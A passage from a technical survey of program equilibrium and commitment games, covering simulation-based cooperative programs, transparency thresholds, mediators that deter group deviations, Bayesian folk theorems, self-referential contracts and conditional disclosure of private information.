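Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move. Each simulation corresponds to an earlier round. He extends the method to other two-player games by turning strategies for a repeated game into programs for a single play. However, Cooper and colleagues point out that these programs can respond only to the opponent's most recent simulated action, which limits the equilibria they can support.

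### Stopping together or separately

With three players, a program may need to simulate the other two. Each simulation starts two more unless it stops, so simulations can multiply faster than random stopping ends them. Cooper and colleagues show that when ε is below 1/2, the probability that the whole process ever stops is at most ε/(1 − ε), or about 5% if ε is 0.05.

Their solution is to fix the depth of the simulations before any of them starts. Each program receives a sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1, and its time step is how many of them come before the first number below ε. At step 0 it acts immediately. At a later step it simulates all the programs at every earlier step, by giving them the same sequence with some of its first numbers removed, and then responds to the resulting history. Each simulation is at a lower step than the program that started it, so the process ends.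 A simulated program has no information about how many steps come after its own, just as players in a repeated game may not know which round is the last.

If all the programs receive the same random sequence, they are always at the same step and see the same history. Cooper and colleagues prove that they can then reach any payoffs that are feasible with correlation and give every player more than their minimax value. For small ε, the programs' expected running time would be infinite because they would repeat many identical simulations, but storing each result for reuse makes it finite.

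Without shared randomness, the programs are at different steps and may reach different conclusions about whether anyone has deviated. Cooper and colleagues show why this matters with an example in which three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If one or two defect, each defector gets 14 and those who don't defect get 0. If all three defect, the third defector gets 0. If two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9, but if only one does, the lawyer cannot stop a defector.

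Tennenholtz's theorem makes (10,10,10) an equilibrium payoff because two pirates can hold the third to 9, but only if both hire a lawyer in the same play. Suppose pirate 1 defects with probability 3/4, and each of the others independently detects this with the same probability. Both hire a lawyer in only 9/16 of plays, so pirate 1 expects 10.75. If they punish by defecting instead, pirate 1 still gets 14 from each defection and expects about 10.66.

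More elaborate simulations do not solve the problem. Cooper and colleagues show that, excluding programs that strategically fail to halt, any program that learns about others only by running them is effectively at a random time step and can detect only deviations at earlier steps. Suppose pirate 1 defects from step k onwards, where k is the latest step that pirate 1 reaches with probability at least 3/4. To deter this, pirate 2 must reach step k + 1 with probability at least 3/4. But pirate 2 could then defect from step k + 1, and to deter that, pirate 1 would have to reach step k + 2 with probability at least 3/4, which contradicts the choice of k. Simulation without shared randomness therefore cannot reach every payoff in Tennenholtz's theorem.

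If each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action, punishments work even when they do not coincide. Cooper and colleagues prove that their programs can then reach any payoffs that are feasible without correlation and give every player more than their minimax value.

Some other games need different simulation programs. In one, the first player can keep $3 or send it to the second player, in which case it doubles to $6. The second player can then keep everything or return $4. If the first player simulates the second once and sends the money only if the simulation returns $4, the second gains by keeping everything with a small probability q. Its expected payoff is then (1 − q)(2 + 4q), which is more than the $2 it gets by always returning $4. If the first player runs two independent simulations and requires both to return $4, the expected payoff becomes (1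 − q)²(2 + 4q), which is never above $2, so the second player can do no better than submit a program that always returns $4. Exactly which payoffs simulation can reach without shared randomness is an open question.

A proof-based program cooperates if it finds a short enough proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that two copies of such a program cooperate with each other when the limit on proof length is high enough. Oesterheld showed in 2022 that proof-based programs also cooperate with the random-stopping program. However, Cooper and colleagues note that it may be impossible to prove anything about an opponent as hard to interpret as a large neural network.

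### Seeing only part of the opponent

All of these models let a program read or run its actual opponent. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the program a belief, which is a probability distribution over the programs the opponent might have submitted. A transparency map determines which belief the program receives for each possible opponent.

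If the belief always identifies the opponent with certainty, the model becomes an ordinary program game. If the belief is the same for every opponent, choosing a program amounts to choosing an action, and the equilibria in definite programs produce exactly the original game's equilibria in definite actions. Duclaux and colleagues show that the same result holds when the belief gives some information about the opponent but both players can change what their programs do without changing what the opponent sees. For example, a player who observes the other program only on a fixed set of test inputs cannot deter the opponent from choosing a program that behaves differently on other inputs.

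To study the cases in between, Duclaux and colleagues used a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 2 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, and 3 for a lone defector and −1 for the other player. Players chose from eight programs. Two always played the same action, four ran the opponent against test programs, and two searched for proofs. Each program cooperated if it assigned a total probability of at least α to opponents with which it would cooperate. A higher α, which Duclaux and colleagues call caution, means a program needs stronger evidence to cooperate.

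The beliefs gave higher probability to programs similar to the actual opponent, with similarity measured by either behaviour or source code structure. Duclaux and colleagues defined transparency as the average share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). They varied transparency in steps of 0.01 and calculated the equilibria at each level. They also simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs became more common.

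At full transparency, mutual cooperation occurred with probability 1, 11/18 or 0, depending on the equilibrium, and all 1,000 simulated populations reached full cooperation. At lower levels, full cooperation first became an equilibrium at these thresholds:

| Caution (α) | Threshold with behavioural signals | Threshold with source-code signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
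| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At or above the threshold, every simulated population reached full cooperation, although mutual defection also remained an equilibrium. Below the threshold, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled and mutual cooperation occurred about a fifth of the time. More cautious programs need more transparency because any remaining probability that the opponent is a defector counts against cooperating, and at α = 1 even a tiny probability prevents cooperation.

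These are equilibria only among the eight programs, so a player might still gain by switching to some other program. The thresholds also depend on an unsolved problem in logic about the length of certain proofs, which determines how one of the proof-based programs plays against two of the others. The table assumes that these proofs are too long for the program to find. If they are short enough, high transparency still supports full cooperation, but at the higher caution levels, separate ranges of low transparency support it too. Full cooperation is not an equilibrium at the transparency levels between those ranges and the high levels, so raising transparency can sometimes remove that equilibrium.

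## Mediators, group deviations and private information

Programs and devices sustain cooperation only if they recognize one another. Players can avoid this requirement if they all trust the same third party. A mediator is a reliable party that offers to play for anyone who delegates to it, following a rule announced in advance, but it cannot force anyone to delegate. *Strong mediated equilibrium* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2009; first version 2006) uses mediators to guard against several players deviating together, a threat that the folk theorems leave aside.

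### Delegating to a mediator

Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues, in *Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games*, give a compact definition. For every non-empty set T of players, the mediator has a probability distribution ψ_T over the joint actions of the players in T. In the mediated game, each player either picks an ordinary action or delegates. If the players in T delegate, the mediator draws their actions s_T from ψ_T, while the others play the actions a they picked for themselves. Player i's expected payoff is then

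Σ ψ_T(s_T) × u_i(s_T, a), summed over all joint actions s_T.

In a mediated equilibrium, every player delegates to the mediator, and no player can gain by acting alone. In a strong mediated equilibrium, no group of players can make all its members better off by acting for itself.

Tennenholtz illustrates this with the Prisoner's Dilemma. The mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. Delegation becomes a third choice:

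| | Delegate | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 4, 4 | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Cooperate** | 0, 6 | 4, 4 | 0, 6 |
| **Defect** | 1, 1 | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both delegate, a player who switches to cooperating gets 0 instead of 4, and one who switches to defecting gets 1. They can't both gain by switching together either, because no outcome gives both more than 4. Mutual defection is still an ordinary equilibrium but not a strong one, since both players would gain by delegating together. Delegating is also at least as good as either other choice whatever the opponent does, so a player doesn't need to trust the opponent to accept the offer.

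A mediator acts for the players who delegate to it, and can change their actions if another player refuses to delegate. A correlation device can only recommend actions, which in fight-or-relinquish achieves only (2,2). In the same game, a mediator can toss a coin to decide which player fights if both delegate, and fight on a player's behalf if only that player delegates. If the other player delegates, each player then expects 5 from delegating and at most 2 from refusing.

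The devices of Kalai and colleagues also reach (5,5), without a third party. If only one player at a time can deviate, mediators and commitment devices sustain the same payoffs. Both can produce any correlated strategy and hold a lone deviator down to the payoff that the others can impose by punishing jointly. The mediator just makes this easier, because it can toss the coin itself and the players don't have to write matching texts.

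A third party that can pay players but not play for them is weaker. In another of Tennenholtz's examples, two players choose between a fast and a slow service provider. A player alone on the fast one gets 6 and a player alone on the slow one gets 4. If they share a provider, each gets half as much. The third party promises the first player 10 if both choose the fast provider, and the second player 10 if both choose the slow one. Whatever the other does, the first player now does best with the fast provider and the second with the slow one, so they choose different providers and the third party pays nothing. But such promises are free only if the desired outcome is already a Nash equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the third party would have to pay each cooperator at least 2 to match the 6 that a lone defector gets.

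### Deviations by groups

Strong equilibria rarely exist in ordinary games. Monderer and Tennenholtz's main results, summarized by Tennenholtz, show that mediators can create them in many symmetric games. In a symmetric game, all players have the same actions, and swapping two players' actions swaps their payoffs.

One result says that every balanced symmetric game has a strong mediated equilibrium with the highest possible total payoff. To define "balanced", let v(S) be the largest total payoff that the members of a group S can guarantee themselves by coordinating, whatever the others do. A game is balanced if its core is non-empty, which means that the players can divide the best total for everyone so that each group S receives at least v(S). In a symmetric game v depends only on the size of the group. If any division satisfies all the groups, equal shares do too, so the condition becomes

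v(s)/s ≤ v(n)/n for every group size s,

where n is the number of players.

In a symmetric game, the mediator picks a combination of actions with the highest total payoff and assigns the roles at random, so each player expects v(n)/n. If a group of size s refuses to delegate, the mediator has the remaining players hold the group's total to v(s). The deviators then average at most v(s)/s, which is no more than the v(n)/n they expected, so they can't all gain.

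The other result needs no assumption about balance. In a symmetric game with n players, a mediated equilibrium with the highest total payoff is stable against all groups of up to k players if k! divides n. For any s up to k, the players can then split into n/s equal groups of size s. Each group can guarantee itself v(s), so v(n) is at least (n/s) × v(s), which is the inequality above. Tennenholtz remarks that the Israeli parliament has 120 members, or 5!, so a mediator could protect it against groups of up to five. Members can't give away their votes, but they could commit to following the mediator's algorithm.

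When k! does not divide n, such an equilibrium may or may not exist. Suppose three players each choose left or right, and a player who is alone on one side wins 1. A mediator that treats them equally can give each an expected payoff of 1/3. But two players could leave the mediator and toss a coin to decide who goes left and who goes right. The third has to join one of them, so the other wins, and each of the pair has an expected payoff of 1/2. The mediator could still protect an unequal arrangement in which the same two players share all the wins.

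In voting, what a mediator can achieve depends on its power to punish. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, every voting rule with at least three possible winners, except dictatorship, sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting their preferences. Peleg and Procaccia, in *Mediators and Truthful Voting*, ask whether a mediator can remove this incentive. If one voter lies, the mediator can usually make the others vote for the liar's least favourite candidate. But it cannot always punish a group. Suppose five voters use plurality rule, and candidate *a* wins with two votes while the other three voters each support a different candidate and all rank *a* last. If these three unite behind another candidate, the remaining two cannot stop them. Peleg and Procaccia therefore design other voting rules under which a mediator can deter every group from lying.

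Some mediators know only who has deviated, while others also see what the deviators are doing, as a router sees the traffic that passes through it. A mediator with this extra information can tailor its punishment to the deviation. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz found in *Routing Mediators* that one natural class of these better-informed mediators secures fair and efficient outcomes against group deviations in a very wide class of games.

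### Players who cannot swap roles

Davis and colleagues measure what mediators can do in load-balancing games, where each player chooses a machine to run a job and wants a low delay. In their first example, n equal jobs can use machine L, where the delay is always 1 + ε for some small ε > 0, or machine R, where each job's delay is 1 if all n jobs use it and 0 otherwise. R is faster whatever the others do, so without a mediator every player uses it, even if recommended to use L, and the total delay is n.

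A mediator can send one job, chosen at random, to L and the others to R. The total cost falls to 1 + ε, and each player's expected cost is (1 + ε)/n. If a player refuses to delegate, the mediator sends all the other jobs to R, and that player's cost is at least 1. Games with equal jobs are symmetric, so a mediator can always achieve the lowest total cost in them.

Jobs of different sizes can't swap roles so easily. Take one job of size 1 and another of size 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The cost of using machine L equals its load, and the cost of using R is 1 + 2√2, or about 3.83, times its load. Davis and colleagues weight each job's cost by its size when they add up the total:

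| Small job | Large job | Small job's cost | Large job's cost | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | L | 3.41 | 3.41 | 11.66 |
| R | L | 3.83 | 2.41 | 9.66 |
| L | R | 1 | 9.24 | 23.31 |

The second row is best overall, but it gives the small job's owner a cost of 3.83, and the owner can guarantee a cost of at most 3.41 by choosing L. The mediator could compensate the owner by occasionally using the third row, but the extra cost would exactly cancel the saving. The cost of the best mediated outcome is therefore 11.66/9.66, or about 1.207, times the optimum. Davis and colleagues prove that this is the worst ratio for two jobs when costs are proportional to load. For more than two jobs, they know only that the worst ratio is between 1.207 and 2.618.

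If costs can rise with load in any way, mediation doesn't improve the worst case. The best Nash equilibrium and the best mediated equilibrium can each cost up to Δ times the optimum, where Δ is the total size of the jobs divided by the size of the smallest. A game with two jobs, of sizes 1 and 99, comes close to this limit. Machine L is free up to a load of 99 and costs each job 0.99 beyond that, while R costs 1 for the small job alone and 1,000 for any larger load. Sending only the small job to R would bring the weighted total down to 1. But its owner prefers L, where the job's cost is 0.99. That raises the total to 99, and the mediator cannot offer the owner a better deal without raising it further. In other games of the same kind, such as the one with n equal jobs, mediation still cuts the cost by a factor of nearly Δ.

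### Devices as messages

In all these games, players know one another's payoffs and circumstances. In a Bayesian game, each player has a type, a piece of private information drawn from a distribution that everyone knows.

Kalai and colleagues use the example of a buried treasure to show that commitment devices can serve a second purpose when players have private information. The treasure is equally likely to be at any of three locations, and it takes two people to dig it up. Player 1 lives at the first location and player 2 at the second, and each knows only whether the treasure is at their own home. They must each choose where to go without communicating. If each stays home when the treasure is there and otherwise goes to the other's home, they succeed with probability 2/3. No plan does better, because a player who knows only that the treasure isn't at home must still guess between the other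 two locations.

Each player can instead have two devices, one stubborn and one flexible. The stubborn device always goes to its owner's home. The flexible device goes to the other player's home if the other device is stubborn, and to the third location if the other device is also flexible. Each player submits the stubborn device if the treasure is at their own home and the flexible one otherwise. The players now always meet at the treasure, because each player's choice of device reveals to the other device whether the treasure is at that player's home.

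The two treasure hunters want the same thing, so neither has a reason to mislead the other. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (Forges, 2013) shows that when players' interests differ and they choose devices after learning their own types, the equilibrium payoffs are exactly those that meet three conditions.

- They are feasible, meaning that some rule μ, which assigns a correlated strategy to each combination of types, produces them.
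- They are interim individually rational. For each player there is a joint punishment by the others, which may depend on the punishers' own types, such that no type of that player does better by facing it. The same punishment has to work against every type, because the punishers don't know which one they face.
- They are incentive compatible. If x_j(t) is what player j expects when j's type is t, then x_j(t) must be at least what this type would expect if μ treated j as any other type.

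The last condition is needed because a device can't check its owner's type, so a player can submit the device meant for another type undetected. The condition can rule out efficient outcomes, since players may have to accept some waste to make lying unattractive.

Private information also weakens the link between commitment games and repeated games. *Folk theorems for Bayesian (public good) games* compares the two when each player's payoff depends only on that player's own type and one punishment works against every type. Commitments in a single play can achieve every equilibrium payoff of the infinitely repeated game. The repeated game can't always achieve the payoffs that commitments can, and it may have no equilibrium.

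### Contracts that refer to one another

In *Definable and contractible contracts*, Peters and Szentes (2012) wanted a single language in which players could write any conditional contract they liked. Such contracts can refer to themselves. For example, Pennsylvania exempts out-of-state workers from its income tax if their home state has a reciprocal agreement, which is defined as an agreement that exempts residents of states with reciprocal agreements.

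Peters and Szentes make sense of this with Gödel codes, which give every text in a formal language its own whole number. A contract is a function of the other contracts' codes. It can't simply contain its own code, because writing the number into the text would change the text and therefore the code. In a 2009 draft, Peters and Szentes explain the way around this. They start with a template that has a blank, x:

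*Cooperate if the other contract's code is the code of the text obtained by decoding x and writing x into its blank; otherwise defect.*

The template also has a code, say g. Writing g into the template's blank produces the finished contract. To apply the contract, one decodes g to recover the template, then writes g into its blank to reproduce the finished contract. The contract therefore cooperates only with exact copies of itself.

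The language includes every function that a finite text can define in arithmetic, even functions that no computer could evaluate. Every contract therefore has a definite result, and the halting problem doesn't arise. A contract can also respond to the function that another contract defines, however that contract is worded, which would overcome the fragility of matching programs. But no general procedure can tell whether two texts define the same function, so a court might be unable to apply such a contract. Peters and Szentes's equilibria don't depend on such contracts, because they use only computable ones.

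When all payoffs are known, these contracts yield another folk theorem. With private information, they can support fewer outcomes than a central mechanism designer, who could collect reports in confidence and then commit everyone to an action. *Contractible contracts in common agency problems* (Szentes, 2015) explains that different types of a player would like to commit to different actions, but a contract that suits only one type reveals that type to the other players. The others can use what they learn, because contracts may leave them several actions to choose from later. Players therefore often do better if several of their types offer the same contract. They can reach the same outcomes as a mechanism in which all messages are public and anyone who stays out can restrict their own actions in response to the others' messages.

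Celik and Peters note in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design* that Forges avoids an infinite regress by restricting which contracts are available, whereas Peters and Szentes allow any contract that can be written as a finite text.

### Disclosure with conditions

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) lets players prove their types to some opponents and not others, which neither approach above allows. Each player's device chooses an action and determines, for each opponent, whether to disclose the player's true type. Disclosure is verifiable, so players can withhold their types but can't fake them.

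In equilibrium, each device discloses its owner's type to every device it recognizes. If all the devices recognize one another, they play the target for the actual types. If one player deviates, the others share their types among themselves but hide them from the deviator, because the punishment they carry out may work only while the deviator is unsure of those types. DiGiovanni and Clifton argue that Peters and Szentes's contracts support fewer outcomes because they disclose unconditionally, which leaves the punishers open to exploitation.

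In the resulting folk theorem, the equilibrium payoffs are all those that are feasible and interim individually rational, provided the players can observe a common random signal. The theorem no longer requires incentive compatibility.

*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) illustrates the value of this with an example about two countries. Country 1 offers to split a territory worth 1, and war follows if country 2 refuses. Suppose that war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 and that country 2 wins with probability 0.7 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. Country 1 believes that country 2's army is strong with probability 0.3. Country 1's best offer is to give country 2 a share of 0.2, which country 2 accepts only if it is weak. Country 1's expected payoff is then 0.62. A strong country 2 fights and has an expected payoff of 0.6.

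A strong country 2 could let inspectors in, but they would also discover a weak point that country 1 could attack. Country 1 would offer only 0.6 even after seeing the army, so country 2 would gain nothing from inspection and would expose itself to attack.

Forges's devices can't guarantee peace either. Without verification, a weak country would claim to be strong, so both types would have to receive the same share. A strong country 2 needs at least 0.6, which leaves country 1 at most 0.4, less than the 0.48 it can expect by always going to war.

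Conditional disclosure solves the problem. Country 2's device admits the inspectors only if country 1's device commits not to attack the weak point and to give country 2, say, 0.65 if it is strong and 0.25 if it is weak. There is no war, both types of country 2 gain 0.05, and country 1's expected payoff rises to 0.63.

Often, though, players don't need such devices. If country 2 could prove its strength without exposing its weak point, it would do so whenever it was strong, so country 1 would conclude from its silence that it was weak. Economists call this unravelling. Conditional disclosure matters when players can't reveal useful information without also revealing dangerous information, or when they prefer to stay silent for other reasons. In one auction that DiGiovanni and Clifton discuss, two firms pay their bids, win or lose, and neither reveals how much it values the prize. A firm with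 value s, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, has an expected payoff of s²/2. With conditional disclosure, the firm with the higher value could win with a tiny bid, and each firm's expected payoff would be nearly s².

Devices that recognize only exact copies are fragile here too, so DiGiovanni and Clifton also extend Oesterheld's random-stopping program. Their version simulates the other players' programs to check whether they disclose their private information and play the target, and a shared random signal determines when all the simulations stop. Cooper and colleagues point out that the two-player version is very similar to Oesterheld's program, with the target in place of cooperation and the minimax punishment in place of defection. The equilibrium is only approximate, because a deviator can gain up to u((1 − ε)⁻² − 1), where ε is the stopping probability and u is the largest payoff in the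 game. This is about 2% of u when ε is 0.01.

A program that others can read may reveal the information it is supposed to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping private information in a separate module, or letting copies of the programs inspect one another inside a secure box. The copies would output only the actions and disclosures that the devices chose, and the box would delete its contents if any copy tried to output anything else.
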